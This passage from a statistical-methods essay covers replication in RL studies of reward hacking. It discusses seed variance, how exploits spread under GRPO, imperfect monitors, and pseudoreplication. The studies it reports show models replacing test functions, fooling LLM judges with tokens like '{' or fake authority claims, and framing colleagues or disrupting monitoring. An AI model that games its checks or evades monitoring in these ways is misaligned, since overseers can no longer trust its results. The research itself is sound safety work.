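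In most of these runs, exploitation either stayed at or near zero or broke out, reaching between 40% and 60%. Four screening runs and one penalty run ended above 20%. Three runs screened with the judge using the same settings, and exploitation broke out in two of them.

With three seeds, it is hard to tell whether one monitor is better than another or just had luckier runs. One of three penalty runs broke out when the true-label check was right 90% of the time, but none of three did with the probe, which was right only 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that the probe may pick up signs that come before an exploit. That may be true, but if each run had a one-in-three chance of breaking out under either monitor, all three probe runs would still stay clean about 30% of the time.

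Inoculation prompting gave similarly uneven results. The training prompt tells the model that exploiting is acceptable, in the hope that it will not exploit when the prompt is absent. Some runs ended with low exploitation rates, while in others the model learned the exploit almost completely. A single run with a more detailed version of the original prompt reached only about 21% exploitation, but either the prompt or the seed could explain the lower rate. A later paper on this work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, names variability across training runs as one of the challenges for such methods.

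### Paired seeds from the UK AI Security Institute

Two runs of the same recipe can match on whether the model learns to cheat and still differ in its other behavior. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. They fine-tuned four open models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat in a coding environment, then trained each model with reinforcement learning in such an environment, once with each of two seeds. The two Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, and the two GPT-OSS models did not in either run.

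Misalignment results differed much more between seeds. The Frame Colleague test measures whether the model will frame a colleague, and another test measures whether it will disrupt monitoring. In a third set of runs, a configuration mistake caused the training prompt to also describe the cheats.

| Share of misaligned responses | Frame Colleague, seed 1 | Frame Colleague, seed 2 | Monitor Disruption, seed 1 | Monitor Disruption, seed 2 |
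|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents only | 65% | 39% | 4% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents only | 25% | 15% | 9% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 44% | 71% | 2% | 3% |

If each rate comes from 100 episodes, the difference between 65% and 39% has a standard error of about 7 points, so sampling noise cannot plausibly explain it. The difference between 25% and 15% could be sampling noise. In the first two rows, the seed with the higher rate on one test has the lower rate on the other, so neither run is simply "more misaligned". An overall score that averages several tests hides most of these differences. For Olmo 7B with documents only, the two seeds had overall scores of 12.8% and 10.0%.

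Some of the gap may come from timing. Golechha and colleagues picked most of the checkpoints by hand, right after exploitation peaked, and exploitation can come and go within a run. One of their Olmo 32B runs learned to cheat and then stopped. In several long runs, reward fell to almost nothing before the model learned to cheat again, more robustly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, also saw exploit attempts rise, fall and rise again in coding tasks where the model could rewrite its grading program. Two runs can therefore follow similar paths at different speeds and look very different at step 200.

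### How a rare exploit takes over

The Qwen3-4B runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Many other reinforcement-learning runs use this algorithm or a closely related one. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get a normalized advantage.

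Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, and 15 of its 16 attempts fail and earn 0. The other attempt replaces the tests and earns 1. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1/16 · 15/16) ≈ 0.242. The exploit's advantage is

(1 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ 3.9,

which is the highest value possible in a group of 16. Each failure gets about −0.26. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get 3.75 for the exploit.) The size of the reward makes no difference, because it cancels in the division.

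More generally, if a fraction q of the group earns the reward, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). This is 1 when the model solves the problem half the time. A lone exploit on a hard problem therefore gets almost four times the advantage of an honest success on a problem of medium difficulty.

The update makes that exploit more likely, probably on other problems too, because the same trick works on every problem. The model then samples it more often, gets more reward from it, and receives more updates in the same direction. At an initial rate of 0.09%, with 256 rollouts per step, an exploit appears about once every four steps. At 1%, each step contains two or three exploits on average, and at 10% about 26.

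This feedback pushes runs toward exploit rates near 0% or 100%. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model. The same is true when all 16 use the exploit. As a result, there is little to push the rate up near 0% or down near 100%, but in between the exploit spreads quickly. A run that ends at an intermediate rate may have stopped while the exploit was still spreading.

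Monitor errors can also make runs with the same recipe differ by chance. In the penalty run that broke out, an honest correct solution earned 3.5, with 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. A failed solution or a flagged exploit earned 0.5, and an exploit the monitor missed earned 3.5. The monitor was right 90% of the time, so an exploit's expected reward was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, still more than a failed solution earned. But the model had tried few exploits early on, so their actual average reward depended on how many the monitor happened to miss. Around step 50 it missed a few, and exploits briefly earned more than the average attempt. By about step 100, they made up a fifth of all rollouts. Another seed with the same expected reward could have different early outcomes and not break out by step 200.

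The researchers suggest increasing the penalty so that a flagged exploit earns −0.5. The average exploit would then earn −0.1, less than a failure earns, but the model would also lose more whenever the monitor flagged an honest solution.

### When runs differ in whether they find the exploit

Chance can also make runs diverge earlier, before a model has tried the exploit. If the exploit appears in a fraction r of rollouts, the probability that a run of 51,200 rollouts contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − r)^51,200. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of exploits is 0.51 and the probability is 40%. In the other 60% of runs, the exploit never occurs, so the reward cannot reinforce it.

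| Initial rate | Expected exploits per run | Runs that sample it at least once | Chance that three seeds disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.1 | 99.4% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.51 | 40% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 14% |

The last column gives the probability that at least one of three seeds samples the exploit and at least one does not. At 1 in 100,000, a study with three seeds would usually get a mixed result, even though all three runs used the same starting model and settings.

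These figures assume that the initial rate stays constant until the first exploit. But reinforcement learning changes how the model writes code even before it finds a loophole, and this could make an unusual trick rarer or more common. The rises and falls that Wu and Tang saw also show that a constant rate is a simplification, at least once exploitation has begun.

Finding an exploit once may not be enough for it to spread, because one update changes the model only slightly and later updates may undo the change. An exploit that first appears at step 190 also has almost no time to spread before training stops. So if the rate stayed at 1 in 100,000 until the first exploit, exploits would spread in fewer than 40% of runs.

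The Qwen3-4B runs belong near the top of the table. At 0.09%, a run would contain about 46 exploits or attempted exploits even if the rate never rose, so the monitors are a better explanation for why some runs stayed clean than failure to find the loophole, which cannot explain it. Whether a run happens to find the exploit matters more when the model almost never tries it, and a small test before training cannot show how rare such an exploit is. A test of 1,000 episodes would most likely show no cases at any of the three lowest rates in the table, even though nearly every run would sample the exploit at one of those rates and only one in twenty would at another.

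### Which exploit wins

The outcome is more predictable when a model already produces the exploit at every step. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with another language model judging whether each answer matched the correct one. Some of these judges have strange flaws, such as accepting an answer that consists only of "{" or of the words "Thought process:". Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 rollouts per step, they calculated

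exposure = 256 × (rate at which the model produces the pattern) × (rate at which the judge accepts it).

This is the number of rewarded exploits expected per step at the start of training.

The original model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three unmodified control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on data in which each pattern appeared in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They counted a pattern as exploited once its rate had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

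Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of these runs, and the rate at which the model wrote each pattern did so in only two. A pattern has little effect if the model never writes it or the judge never accepts it, however high the other rate is. Patterns with twice the exposure were exploited in about half as many steps. Each pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited.

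The same runs support the account of advantages. Every breakout happened on problems that the model rarely solved, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often on easier problems. In a group of eight, an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones, because many honest answers to those also earned the reward. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

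In the main runs, the seed also changed which patterns the researchers planted most often, so comparing those runs cannot isolate the effect of chance. Six further runs are closer to true replicates. They form three pairs, and the two runs in each pair have the same judge, planted patterns (two per run) and doses, but different seeds.

| Planted patterns | Seed | Exposures | Exploited first | Exploited later |
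|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority; claim of proof | 0 | 3.3; 1.4 | authority, step 60 | none |
| Claim of authority; claim of proof | 1 | 3.4; 0.9 | authority, step 50 | proof, step 70 |
| "{"; "Thought process:" | 0 | 4.3; 1.5 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
| "{"; "Thought process:" | 1 | 4.6; 1.2 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
| Claim of proof; fake system notice | 0 | 3.2; 1.4 | proof, step 60 | none |
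| Claim of proof; fake system notice | 1 | 3.7; 1.6 | proof, step 50 | none |

In every pair of seeds, both models exploited the same pattern first, within ten steps of each other. Their later behavior differed more. In the first pair, one model kept claiming authority to the end, while the other switched to claiming proof. In the second pair, both models switched, but one switched 120 steps after the other, so an evaluation at step 100 would have found them using different exploits.

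The same advantage calculation explains the switches. Early in training, most attempts fail, so any accepted pattern beats the group's average. Once one exploit fills most of the group, the average rises to that exploit's acceptance rate. Another pattern can then become more common only if the judge accepts it more often and the model still produces it. The judge in the first pair accepted claims of proof 90% of the time and claims of authority 61% of the time. With seed 0, however, claims of proof had already disappeared from the model's outputs, so training could not reinforce them.

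These results cover one small model and patterns that researchers planted at rates far above natural ones. The first winner was predictable because it earned at least three rewards per step from the start. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 rollouts has an exposure of at most 0.003, so the seed may determine whether the model ever samples it. If researchers already know a loophole exists, measuring its exposure can help them judge whether it is likely to take over in every run or only in some.

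### Why the average run may not exist

An average and a standard deviation describe results well when all the runs lie close together, as they do in Yu and colleagues' results, but poorly when the runs fall into two groups. The Greek models averaged 73.8, but none scored within 2 points of that. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the penalty runs with the 90%-accurate monitor averaged 15% exploitation. Only one of the three began exploiting often, so its rate must have been about 45% if the others stayed near zero.

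Suppose that each run of a regime has a one-in-three chance of breaking out to 50% exploitation and otherwise stays at zero. The true average is 16.7% and the true standard deviation is 23.6 points. Taking 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average gives a range from −30% to 63%, which includes impossible rates and no hint that runs end at only two values. A study with three runs would report one of four results:

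| Runs that break out | Probability | Average rate | Standard deviation of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 44% | 17% | 29 points |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 29 points |
| 3 | 4% | 50% | 0 points |

A third of such studies would find no variation between runs, and most of those would also conclude that the training regime is free of exploitation. Running more episodes with the same three models would not reveal the mistake.

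The average also combines how often runs break out with how high the rate goes when they do, and developers may need to know these separately. If a fraction b of runs breaks out with a typical rate of h, and the rest have a rate of l, the average is bh + (1 − b)l. The average is the same if every run reaches 17% as it is if a third of runs reach 50% and the rest stay near zero, but only in the second case could a developer train several models, test them and keep a clean one. Likewise, a monitor that halves the chance of a breakout lowers the average as much as one that halves the rate after a breakout, though the two have different effects on any single run.

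Reporting the rate of every run avoids this problem and takes little space when there are only a few. Researchers can then report how many runs exceeded a threshold chosen before seeing the results, and the typical rate above and below it. This is especially useful for comparing reinforcement learning with imitation. Imitation involves no trial and error, so its runs may have similar rates while the reinforcement-learning runs split into a low-rate group and a high-rate group. A difference between the two methods' averages would not show whether reinforcement learning makes every model somewhat worse or a few models much worse.

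## Does the sample size count episodes or training runs?

The sample size is the number of episodes when the claim is about one model. If the claim is about a training regime, the number of runs limits the precision of the estimate, however many episodes the researchers collect. Ecologists studying lakes and fields have the same problem, and they call the mistake of ignoring it pseudoreplication.

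### Eight bags of leaves in one spot

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, introduced the term "pseudoreplication" with an example. An ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different speeds at depths of 1 meter and 10 meters in water, so they place eight mesh bags of leaves at one spot at each depth and measure the loss from each bag after a month. A significance test on the sixteen bags can show that leaves decompose at different speeds in those two spots. It can't show that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much, and the ecologist sampled only one spot at each depth.

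Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. In a comparison of training regimes, each training run is an independent unit, and the episodes from that run are repeated measurements of it. Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

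Collecting more measurements makes the error worse. In another of Hurlbert's examples, an ecologist sprays half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. By chance, one half has 52 beetles per square meter and the other has 50. With three samples from each half, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 6% of the time. The rate rises to 16% with 30 samples, and the same calculation gives about 86% with 300. If the ecologist instead assigns the herbicide to small plots at random and takes one sample from each, the false-positive rate stays at 5% for any number of plots.

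In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) trained the same small network 100,000 times with different seeds for each of seven text-labeling tasks. They split the models into two groups and compared pairs as if each group came from a different method. Depending on the task, between 11% and 34% of the pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. On one task, a gap of about 2 points was enough for significance, but one pair in twenty differed by more than 4.3 points. When they compared the best of 50 runs on each side, chosen using separate development data, between 9% and 29% of the pairs still differed significantly.

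Reimers and Gurevych stress that the significance test is not at fault. The two models in such a pair probably do differ, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the methods that produced them also differ. Reimers and Gurevych's figures come from small networks and may not carry over to language models, but the reasoning does. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against a related mistake in psychological research on language models, which is to analyze 1,000 outputs of one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants.

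### How much information a run adds

Suppose researchers train k models under one regime and collect m episodes from each. Run i produces a model with a true exploit rate pᵢ. These rates vary around the regime's average, μ, with variance σ², which is the between-run variance. The measured rate for model i equals pᵢ plus a sampling error with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. Averaging over k independent runs divides both variances by k, so the arm's average has variance

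σ²/k + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(km).

Extra episodes reduce only the second term.

For example, a regime might have an average exploit rate of 2% and a standard deviation between runs of 2 percentage points, a modest spread compared with the monitored Qwen3-4B runs. With three runs of 1,000 episodes each, the first term alone gives a standard error of 1.15 points and the second alone gives 0.25. Together they give 1.18 points, so the researchers would know the regime's average only very roughly. If they treated the 3,000 episodes as independent, they would report a standard error of 0.26 points.

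The intraclass correlation, ρ, expresses the same problem as a single number. The label of one episode, from a run picked at random, has variance μ(1 − μ). This splits into σ² and E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], just as it did for tasks, and ρ is the share that lies between runs:

ρ = σ²/[μ(1 − μ)].

In the example, ρ = 0.0004/0.0196 ≈ 0.02. If one episode contains an exploit, another episode from the same run has a 4% chance of containing one, compared with 2% for an episode from a different run.

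Substituting ρ into the variance of the arm's average gives

[μ(1 − μ)/(km)] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that km independent episodes would have. The second is the design effect, the factor by which grouping episodes within runs inflates that variance. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective number of episodes:

km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

As the number of episodes per run (m) grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, the number of runs divided by the intraclass correlation, but never exceeds it. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.0204 ≈ 21.4, so 3,000 episodes give as much information about the regime as 140 independent ones. The limit for three runs is 3/0.0204, or 147. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.02 greatly reduces the effective sample size here, because the design effect multiplies it by 999, one less than the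 number of episodes per run.

| Episodes per run | Design effect | Effective episodes from three runs | Chance that two runs of the same regime differ "significantly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 99 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 140 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 205 | 146 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 2,042 | 147 | 97% |

Increasing the number of episodes per run from 1,000 to 100,000 adds the equivalent of seven independent episodes. Spreading the original 3,000 episodes over 30 runs of 100 would instead raise the effective sample size to 993.

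Published design effects vary with how similar the grouped results are. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), test prompts come in groups of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, each model answered 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature zero, and the repeats were nearly identical. Treating each model's 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

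*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in information that an agent stores for itself, ran five models under each of nine random seeds. Results under the same seed had a correlation of 0.69. This gave a design effect of 3.75, so the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent runs. The study concludes that it should have used more seeds and fewer models. For comparisons within each seed, however, the shared seed effect canceled, so treating the runs as independent made the standard error about 11% too large.

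### Two runs of the same recipe

The last column of the table shows how often researchers would find a significant difference between two runs of the same regime if they considered only the variation between episodes. With 1,000 episodes per run, they would calculate a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference, so any gap above 1.23 points would count as significant. But the measured gap between two such runs has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the gap is normally distributed, it exceeds 1.23 points 67% of the time.

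Exploit rates with this average and spread can't be normally distributed, because about 16% of runs would have a negative rate. If they follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, the false-positive rate is a little over 60%. It can be lower when runs fall into two groups. In the earlier example, where a third of runs reach a 50% exploit rate, two runs fall in different groups 44% of the time, and with 1,000 episodes each, that difference is always significant. The intraclass correlation in this example is 0.4, so three runs provide at most as much information as 7.5 independent episodes.

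Adding runs does not correct the false positives if researchers still analyze the episodes as independent. With ten runs per arm, the true variance of the difference is a tenth as large as with one, but so is the calculated variance, so the test still finds a difference between two identical regimes 67% of the time. To correct this, researchers have to include the variation between runs in the standard error.

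A run with no exploits can also be misleading. In the 2% example with the beta distribution, about one run in twenty would show no exploits in 1,000 episodes. If the episodes were independent draws from the regime, the chance would be about two in a billion. The rule of three gives a valid upper bound of about 0.3% on that model's exploit rate, but the regime's average rate is more than six times that bound.

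These calculations assume that each model attempts a fresh sample of tasks. If all the models attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks adds error that more runs cannot reduce, although part of it cancels when researchers compare two arms.

### How pooling hides the number of runs

Researchers can make the same mistake even with several runs per arm. Hurlbert calls this sacrificial pseudoreplication, because the analysis throws away the available information about variation between units. In an invented example, researchers test whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles by comparing two plots open to foxes with two closed to them. Males make up 63% and 56% of the voles caught in the two plots of one arm, and 60% and 43% in the other. Pooling the animals within each arm gives 61% and 44% males, a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

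But the plot with 43% males supplied 227 of the 303 voles, and the other three plots had similar ratios. If each plot counts equally, the averages are 59.5% and 51.5%, and a t-test on the four plots gives p ≈ 0.47. This test has little power with two plots per arm, but it addresses the question about foxes.

Some researchers first test whether the units within an arm differ and pool them only if the difference is not significant. Hurlbert rejects this too, and both arms in the vole example would have passed the test. In the 2% regime with 100 episodes per run, two runs would pass about 74% of the time. Pooling them would still make the calculated standard error too small, because the test may have lacked the power to detect a real difference.

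*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026) shows how much pooling can change a p-value. The researchers trained two vision-language models, which take both images and text, with ordinary GRPO, and two with a version that adds random noise to the model's internal state at the start of half its attempts. They used two seeds and compared the models on math and reasoning questions. The new method raised average accuracy on benchmarks unlike the training data by 1.0 point with one seed and 0.7 with the other.

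Jerge and colleagues tested the difference with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The p-values for the two seeds were 0.0007 and 0.090, and pooling 21,342 question records across both seeds gave p = 0.00027. But the sample for judging the method is two pairs of runs. A t-test on the two gains gives p ≈ 0.11. If the method had no effect, both gains would have the same sign half the time.

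Jerge and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their two-seed spreads as "variance indicators, not distributions" and noting that their tests measure differences between models, not variation between seeds. The gain may still be real, since average accuracy changed little between the two seeds. But the abstract says the method "significantly improves" reasoning and cites a pooled p-value from the comparison of models without giving the number of runs.

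Researchers cannot estimate between-run variance from a single run per regime. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark for misaligned behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, using one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and ranked the models by how much their behavior worsened. They computed 95% intervals by resampling the test questions, and they say these intervals leave out variation between training seeds and understate the total uncertainty.

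This matters more for some places in the ranking than for others. Qwen3-8B scores 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scores 0.220, and their intervals do not overlap. Each score is an average over 13 fine-tuning runs, which reduces the effect of chance in any one run. But if a single run's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently across datasets, seed variation alone would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 0.02, which is larger than the gap of 0.016. The same error would hardly affect the lead of Ministral-3-14B, which scores 0.565, over the second-ranked model, which scores 0.306.

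Domingues and colleagues also trained matched control models on harmless answers to the same prompts, using the same seeds. They argue that differences from the controls therefore cannot come from training randomness. Sharing a seed removes some of the variation, such as differences in data order, but the two runs still diverge because they learn from different answers, and another seed could give a different gap. The control models generally showed almost no worsening, which is a stronger reason to trust the large effects.

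### What counts as another run

Researchers often evaluate a model at several checkpoints from the same training run, and a chance event early in the run can affect all the later checkpoints. Hurlbert uses the term "temporal pseudoreplication" for treating repeated measurements over time as independent units. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) avoids this by counting each training run from one initialization seed as the unit of replication. It treats checkpoints as repeated measurements and either clusters its standard errors by run or uses a model that gives each run its own baseline.

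When a study reports "seeds", it can also be unclear what was repeated. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports three seeds for each combination of task and agent setup, where each seed is a fresh attempt by an existing model. The study trained no new models. Its unit of analysis is the task, which suits a question about how particular agents perform under different restrictions. Seeds of this kind would not help compare training regimes.

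Runs can also share part of their training. Suppose researchers distill one student model and then start five reinforcement-learning runs from it. The five final models show how much the reinforcement-learning stage varies, but they all inherit the same chance effects from distillation. For a claim about the whole sequence, the five runs are more like one cluster, so the researchers would need to repeat the distillation too. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a project that retrained the language model BERT with different seeds, compares training procedures by treating the seed for initial training, the seed for fine-tuning and the choice of test examples as separate sources of uncertainty.

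### When episodes are enough

A developer deciding whether to release a particular model, or a customer choosing between two finished models, does not need to correct for variation between runs. In the 2% example, the "significant" differences between runs of the same regime are mostly real differences between the two models. They are false positives only if taken as evidence that the training regimes differ. A developer who had trained both models would have good reason to release the one with the lower rate.

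The developer cannot assume that the next model from the same regime will be as good. If the rates in the example follow a beta distribution, about one run in twenty has a true rate above 6%, so each new model needs its own test. Comparisons of released models usually include only one model from each regime, so their results may not generalize to the regimes.

Replication can also be too expensive. In ecology, Lauri Oksanen called pseudoreplication a "pseudoissue" and argued that researchers who study large systems should spend their resources on many unreplicated experiments. Hurlbert replied in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004) that pseudoreplication is an error of analysis and interpretation, and that an experiment without replication does not automatically involve it. He had earlier praised two unreplicated experiments, the deforestation at Hubbard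 Brook and the fertilization of whole lakes in Canada. Both demonstrated their effects convincingly with almost no significance tests.

A very large effect can be just as persuasive in model training. Qwen3-4B models trained with the loophole open differed so much from those trained with it closed that even one run of each would have been strong evidence, especially because closing the loophole also removed the reward for replacing the tests. A large gap is less convincing when both regimes allow the exploit, because single runs under two different monitors, for example, could differ that much by luck.

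Hurlbert also describes a valid test that needs only one unit at each level of a treatment. Researchers could train one model at each of ten levels of leakiness, from none of the graders being exploitable to all of them, and fit a line to the ten exploit rates. The scatter around the line would include the variation between runs, so researchers could use it to test whether the slope differs from zero. If the true relationship is curved, the scatter overstates that variation and the test tends to miss real effects. With breakouts, a few very high rates could also determine most of the slope.

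## How many training runs does each regime need?

A power calculation for training regimes works like the one for episodes, with each run's measured exploit rate in place of each episode's label. If every run gets m episodes, one run's measured rate varies around the regime's average with variance

v = σ² + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/m,

where σ² is the between-run variance. With k runs per arm, the difference between the two arms' averages has a standard error of √((v₁ + v₂)/k). A test at 5% significance has 80% power when the true difference δ is 2.8 standard errors, which gives

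k = 7.85 · (v₁ + v₂)/δ².

If both regimes vary equally, this becomes 15.7 · v/δ², or 16 runs per arm when the standard deviation between runs equals the difference.

The formula gives slightly too few runs because it treats the variance as known. In practice, researchers estimate the variance from the same runs, so a t-test uses a higher cutoff than 1.96 (2.78 with three runs per arm, 2.04 with 17). Adding one run per arm usually makes up the shortfall, but very small studies need two.

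| Standard deviation between runs, relative to the difference | Runs per arm, formula | Runs per arm, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 3 |
| Half | 4 | 6 |
| Equal | 16 | 17 |
| One and a half times | 36 | 37 |
| Double | 63 | 64 |

The regime from the previous section has an average exploit rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing it with a regime that averages 4% and varies just as much requires 17 runs per arm with 10,000 episodes per run, 18 with 1,000, and 28 with 100. If one regime's runs hardly vary, as might happen with distillation, about ten runs per arm are enough.

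*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to benchmark scores. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. The guide warns against substituting the standard deviation between steps of one run or between repeated tests of one model, which is a different quantity and often a smaller one.

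*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that explore grid-world maps, further splits the variance between runs into two kinds. Some seeds produce agents that are better on all maps, while others produce agents that do well only on certain maps. Testing on more maps averages out the map-specific variation but not the overall differences between seeds. The same should hold for exploit rates if some runs learn to exploit only certain tasks. The study also fixed its seeds in advance, using three pilot seeds and then 27 from a random number generator with a prerecorded starting value. This prevents researchers from adding seeds until a result looks good or dropping unlucky ones.

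### Estimating the spread from a pilot

The formula needs the standard deviation between runs, and the obvious way to estimate it is to train a few models first. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked through this procedure for reinforcement learning in simulated robots. They trained two versions of an algorithm with five seeds each. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and a t-test gave p = 0.1. With a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, five seeds per version had a 49% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the measured one, and ten had 81%. A two-sided test needs 13 seeds per version for similar power. When they used ten seeds per version, they found p = 0.0037.

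A small pilot can lead to too few runs because it can underestimate the standard deviation. With five pilot runs, the estimate is on average 6% too low, and about one pilot in six gives a value at least 40% too low. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so even a moderate error can change it substantially. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations, so a one-sided test needs 17 runs per arm. If the pilot estimate were 40% too low, the calculation would give seven runs per arm, and the study would have 48% power.

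A pilot with three runs is worse still. In 22% of such pilots, the estimate is less than half the true value, and the resulting plan has about a quarter of the runs it needs.

Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. For a language model, 20 runs may exceed the budget of the whole study. With a smaller pilot, one precaution is to plan with a value that the true standard deviation probably does not exceed. If the rates are normally distributed, multiplying the pilot's estimate by 2.1 for a three-run pilot, 1.6 for a five-run pilot or 1.2 for a 20-run pilot gives a value at least as high as the true one 80% of the time. After a three-run pilot, this means planning about 4.5 times as many runs as the unadjusted estimate would give.

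None of this helps much if runs either break out or stay clean. In the earlier example where a third of runs break out, about a third of three-run pilots would show no variation between runs, so their estimate of it would be zero even after multiplying by 2.1.

### What published spreads suggest

Spreads from earlier experiments can replace or supplement a pilot. Africa and Mani (2026) provide one of the larger sets in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models to misbehave in specific ways, then measured how much consistency training changed the rate of each misbehavior. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when the prompt or the sampling changes. For five of their methods, they used five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five seeds each.

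The standard deviation of the change in reward hacking ranged from 12.5 to 28.6 percentage points, depending on the method. For emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior that follows from training on a narrow task, it ranged from 1.6 to 5.9 points. If two regimes had these spreads, the runs needed per arm would be:

| Behavior | Standard deviation | Difference sought | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
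| Reward hacking | 13 points | 20 points | 8 |
| Reward hacking | 13 points | 10 points | 28 |
| Reward hacking | 28.6 points | 20 points | 34 |
| Reward hacking | 28.6 points | 10 points | 130 |
| Emergent misalignment | 1.6 points | 5 points | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment | 5.9 points | 5 points | 23 |

The larger figures overstate how many runs a comparison on one starting model would need, because each standard deviation mixes differences between models with differences between seeds. The standard deviation of 28.6 points is for diverse decoding, which samples answers in three different ways and trains on the one that a ranking model puts first. Diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 61.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 44.7 on Mistral-7B and 36.7 on the instruction-tuned Llama. The average reduction over all five models was 27.7 points, so the method's average effect on the other two, Gemma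 and GPT-OSS, must have been close to zero.

Differences between models therefore account for most of the spread. Without them, the standard deviation between seeds is at most about 14 points, so detecting a 10-point difference on a single model would take about 32 runs per arm instead of 130. A study that needs a conclusion about models in general can still use several models, as long as it compares the regimes within each one.

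These values also come from models that misbehaved often, with a reward hacking rate of about 76% before consistency training. A regime with an average exploit rate of 1% cannot have a standard deviation of 28.6 points, and even 5 points would require a few runs with very high rates. For rare behaviors, the ratio in the first table is a safer guide than a standard deviation in points taken from other experiments.

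In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much five runs can show about exploitation during reinforcement learning. They used the loophole from the earlier Qwen3-4B experiment, where the model can replace the function that tests its code, and ran each of eight recipes with ten seeds. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order and number of attempts per problem. For each run they recorded the onset, the first step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. They then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets.

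On average, the medians of the two groups differed by 24%. The gap was 45% for a recipe that left the most exploit-prone problems until last and 9% for one that put the easiest problems first. It was zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because most runs never reached the threshold and were assigned the last step as their onset. Both groups' medians contain error, so the median of five runs would typically miss a recipe's true median by somewhat less, perhaps 17%. When Deng and colleagues ranked the eight recipes by onset, the rankings from the two groups correlated at only 0.67. Five runs per recipe would separate the fastest recipes from the slowest but would often put similar ones in the wrong order.

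### Counting breakouts

If runs fall into two groups, each run gives a yes or a no: exploitation broke out, or it did not. Let b₁ and b₂ be the two regimes' breakout probabilities, with average b̄. The usual formula is

k = [1.96 · √(2b̄(1 − b̄)) + 0.84 · √(b₁(1 − b₁) + b₂(1 − b₂))]² / (b₁ − b₂)².

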